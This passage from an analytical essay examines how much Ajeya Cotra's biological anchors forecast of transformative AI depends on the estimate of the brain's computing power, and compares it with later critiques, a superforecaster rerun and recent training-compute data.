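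The table uses the figures in Part 3 of Cotra's draft. Later summaries differ slightly; Epoch AI's, for example, gives medians of 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one, with weights of 15% and 20%. In both versions, the neural network anchors, where the brain figure counts almost twice, have 65% of the weight.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight | Power to which brain FLOP/s enters |
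|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 1 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 10^31 | 20% | 1.8 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3×10^34 | 30% | 1.8 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 10^38 | 15% | 1.8 |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10% | 1 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 0, or 1 if the error is in the FLOP/s per synapse |

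## How much would the forecast dates move if the brain figure were wrong?

Under the three neural network anchors, a brain figure ten times higher multiplies the computation needed for training by about 63. The resulting delay depends on how fast three trends offset this increase. In Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's forecast, computing prices halve every 2.5 years, algorithmic progress halves the training requirement roughly every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025. Cotra put that spending at $1 billion in 2025 and capped it at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

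Falling hardware prices narrow the gap between the computation that training needs and what a developer can afford by about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. Rising spending adds 0.15, and better algorithms add between 0.09 and 0.15, depending on the anchor, for a typical total of 0.38. Spending reaches its cap of roughly $400 billion around 2042. After that it grows only as fast as the economy, which Cotra put at 3% a year, and the yearly total falls to about 0.25.

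The table shows how much a tenfold increase in the brain figure would delay the forecast date for each anchor. The delays come from simple arithmetic on Cotra's trends, not from her spreadsheet.

| Anchor | Training requirement halves every | Delay before 2042 | Delay after 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| Short-horizon neural network | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
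| Medium-horizon neural network | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Long-horizon neural network | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| Evolution | 2 years | 0 to 2 years | 0 to 4 years |

At the typical rates, a tenfold error in the brain figure moves a neural network anchor's date by about five years if the date falls before the cap, and about seven if it falls after. The lifetime anchor's date is in the late 2020s, so only its three-year delay matters in practice.

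Carlsmith's main range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a factor of 100 on either side of his central figure. Suppose a neural network anchor gives a date of 2052, the median for the whole forecast. That date would move earlier, to about 2039, if the brain needs only 10^13 FLOP/s, and later, to about 2066, if it needs 10^17.

The later date could be much too early, because Cotra also limited two of the trends. She allowed algorithms to improve by only two to five orders of magnitude in total, depending on the anchor, and expected computing prices to level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. By 2052 algorithms would have reached their limit for most anchors, and cheaper computing and economic growth would close the gap by only 0.13 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate the anchor would be reached around 2079, but prices would level off around 2070, which could push the date beyond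 2100. The limits move the early date by a few years at most, so an underestimate of the brain's computing power would distort the forecast more than an equally large overestimate.

The combined median moves less than a single neural network anchor's does. Its shift is a weighted average of the anchors' shifts, with the most weight on anchors that have a lot of probability near 2052. Using Cotra's overall weights as a rough guide, a tenfold change in the brain figure changes the training requirement by about 1.5 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 1.8 for the neural network anchors alone. After 2042, that corresponds to a shift of about six years instead of seven.

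Cotra's forecast already includes the uncertainty about the brain's computing power. She used her whole range for a transformative model's inference compute, which spans six orders of magnitude, to estimate the training requirement. Widening her range of dates because Carlsmith was unsure about the brain would count the same uncertainty twice. Better evidence about the brain would shift and narrow her distribution.

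### Comparison with the other inputs

The main objection in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* is that Cotra used single numbers for the trends in prices, algorithms and spending, so her final distribution leaves out uncertainty about them. She had called these numbers much more tentative than her training estimates and encouraged readers to substitute their own.

The same critique argues that her price forecast was too optimistic, since prices had recently been halving only every three to four years. With a halving time of 3.5 years, an anchor due in 2052 would come about four years later, the same delay that a brain figure about three times higher would cause. The critique concludes that the forecast should be later and more uncertain. One commenter replied that more uncertainty would also make very early dates more likely.

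In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander changed several inputs. He dropped the genome anchor and weighted the other five equally, which quadrupled the weight of the lifetime anchor. He cut the spending cap to 0.1% of GDP and economic growth to 2%, and raised the halving time for computing prices to 3.5 years. He also sped up algorithmic progress, so that training requirements halved every 1.5 years. Together, these changes moved the median from 2052 to about 2065. On the simple trends, a hundredfold increase in the brain figure would move a neural network anchor by roughly as much.

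Some of Alexander's changes make the forecast date earlier and others make it later, so their modest overall effect doesn't show that each input matters little, though Alexander took it as a sign that his changes didn't do much.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, did a more systematic test. In 2022 it ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, 80 of them "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Some of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, so the institute could put the superforecasters' median answers into the model. Rose Hadshar wrote up the results with the institute in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The table shows that report's comparison of the main inputs.

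| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8×10^18 in 2025 | 7×10^17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of computing prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of training requirements | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Cotra's doubling time for spending is longer than two years here because it includes the slower growth she expected later in the century. The institute did not change her distribution of training requirements, including the brain figure. Its median date for transformative AI was about 2090, compared with Cotra's 2050. The most aggressive inputs gave about 2065, and the most conservative gave a date after 2100. Slow growth in spending was the biggest cause of the difference. Many of the superforecasters had started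 from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra worked backwards from what companies might be willing to pay for a transformative model.

So changing only the trends moved the median by 40 years. It also made the forecast more sensitive to the brain figure. On the superforecasters' numbers, changes in prices and spending together increase the available computing power by only 0.11 orders of magnitude a year. Once algorithmic progress had run out, a brain figure that was ten times too low would delay a neural network anchor by about 16 years.

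The rerun is a good test of how the model responds to its inputs, but the late date it produced deserves little weight. According to Hadshar, Epoch AI's estimates had already shown by 2023 that the superforecasters were wrong about the largest training run of 2024. Computing was also cheaper by then than they or Cotra had predicted. The superforecasters also didn't believe the model's output. They put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75%, while the model gave about 35% with their inputs.

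The neural network anchors cover nine orders of magnitude of horizon length, a difference that takes 24 to 36 years to close at Cotra's rates. The difference between the two ends of Carlsmith's main range for the brain takes 19 to 29 years to close, about the same as the gap between the medians of the short- and long-horizon anchors.

Alexander plays down the choice of horizon in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He reports that the forecast barely changes if only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days is kept, because this anchor lies near the middle of the others. But using only the short or only the long horizon would move the date by decades.

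He also rules out a horizon of seconds, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't AGI. But the horizon in Cotra's formula concerns feedback during training, not the length of the tasks the finished model can do. Language models get much of their training from predicting the next token, and they can now do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this suggests that training with short horizons can produce more capable models than Cotra expected.

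### What happened after 2020

Alexander blames the forecast's late dates mostly on how it treated algorithmic progress. He relies on John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of the model, published by Tom Davidson in 2023. Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data on growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

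Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but Crox's figure was 10.7. He estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year (coincidentally the same number) and that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

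*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's explanation of how she chose her rate of algorithmic progress. She had spent less time on this than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can directly optimise for a simple benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model.

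Even without that adjustment, her source implied a yearly improvement of only about 1.7 times, well short of threefold. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room left for improvement.

Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress matter as much as her rates. Under the medium-horizon anchor, the ceiling is an improvement of three orders of magnitude. Halving the computing requirement every two years already reaches that ceiling by about 2040, so faster progress would only reach it sooner. Alexander suggests that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, but in Cotra's model that would also have required raising the ceilings.

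When effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, a tenfold error in the brain figure moves a neural network anchor by less than two years. Going from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's main range moves it by about seven years, compared with 27 on Cotra's simple trends. An error in the brain figure could hardly have caused the late dates by itself. To bring a neural network anchor forward from 2052 to 2030 on her original trends, the brain figure would have to be about 10^11 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

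This holds only while growth stays fast. Spending can't keep multiplying indefinitely, and if it levels off before transformative AI arrives, each factor of ten in the brain figure will again move the forecast dates further. If spending stopped growing while algorithms still improved threefold a year and prices halved every 2.5 years, a tenfold error would move the dates by about three years.

Recent training runs allow a more direct comparison with the anchors. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to data that Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published that December (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The total covers every stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos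 and Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

Cotra thought a leading project could afford to spend $1 billion in 2025, which would have bought about 4×10^26 FLOP at the prices she assumed in 2020. A year later, most of these models used less than a quarter of that amount.

Cotra's anchors, however, describe the compute that training would take with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, six years of progress make each FLOP about 730 times as effective, so 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to roughly 10^29 FLOP in 2020. If they have become six times as efficient each year, the multiplier is about 47,000 and the equivalent is about 5×10^30 FLOP. Cotra's medians are 10^28 FLOP for the lifetime anchor and 10^31 FLOP for the short-horizon anchor. At either rate, models trained with close to 10^26 FLOP have passed the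 lifetime median, and at the faster rate they are within a factor of about two of the short-horizon median.

These models haven't transformed the economy, which is evidence against the lower part of the lifetime anchor's distribution and, more weakly, against combining a low brain figure with a short horizon. If the brain needed only 10^13 FLOP/s, the short-horizon median would be about 3×10^27 FLOP, and models would have passed it by a factor of around 30 even at the slower rate. A longer horizon or a higher brain figure would explain the lack of transformation equally well, so the comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

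Starting from 10^29 in 2026 and growing 10.7 times a year, effective compute would reach the medium-horizon median of 3×10^34 in about 2032.

All of these comparisons assume that gains on benchmarks carry over to a transformative model, which Cotra doubted. If they do, even the threefold rate has already produced nearly three orders of magnitude of improvement, more than the two she allowed for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors by 2100. If the gains carry over only partly, current models are further from her medians than the conversion suggests.

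A better measure of progress in language modelling wouldn't settle this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. It therefore doesn't measure improvements in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

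### Cotra's later dates

Cotra brought her own dates forward before most of this evidence existed. In August 2022, her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from 2050 to about 2040. The main reasons, none of which involved a change to the brain figure, were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, more confidence that training with short horizons could be enough, and surprisingly fast progress in AI.

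She also revised her hardware estimates. Hadshar lists three corrections: a newer chip was two to three times as powerful as the one Cotra had used, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price, and training runs used about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together these made computation roughly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. On her trends, that brings every anchor forward by two to three years before the spending cap, which is about half the effect of a tenfold cut in the brain figure on a neural network anchor.

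In a later comment, Cotra put even odds on a weaker milestone by about 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given only a 9% to 11% chance that anyone could afford to train a transformative model in those years. The two probabilities aren't fully comparable, because the weaker milestone is easier to reach and a project that can afford a training run still needs time to carry it out.
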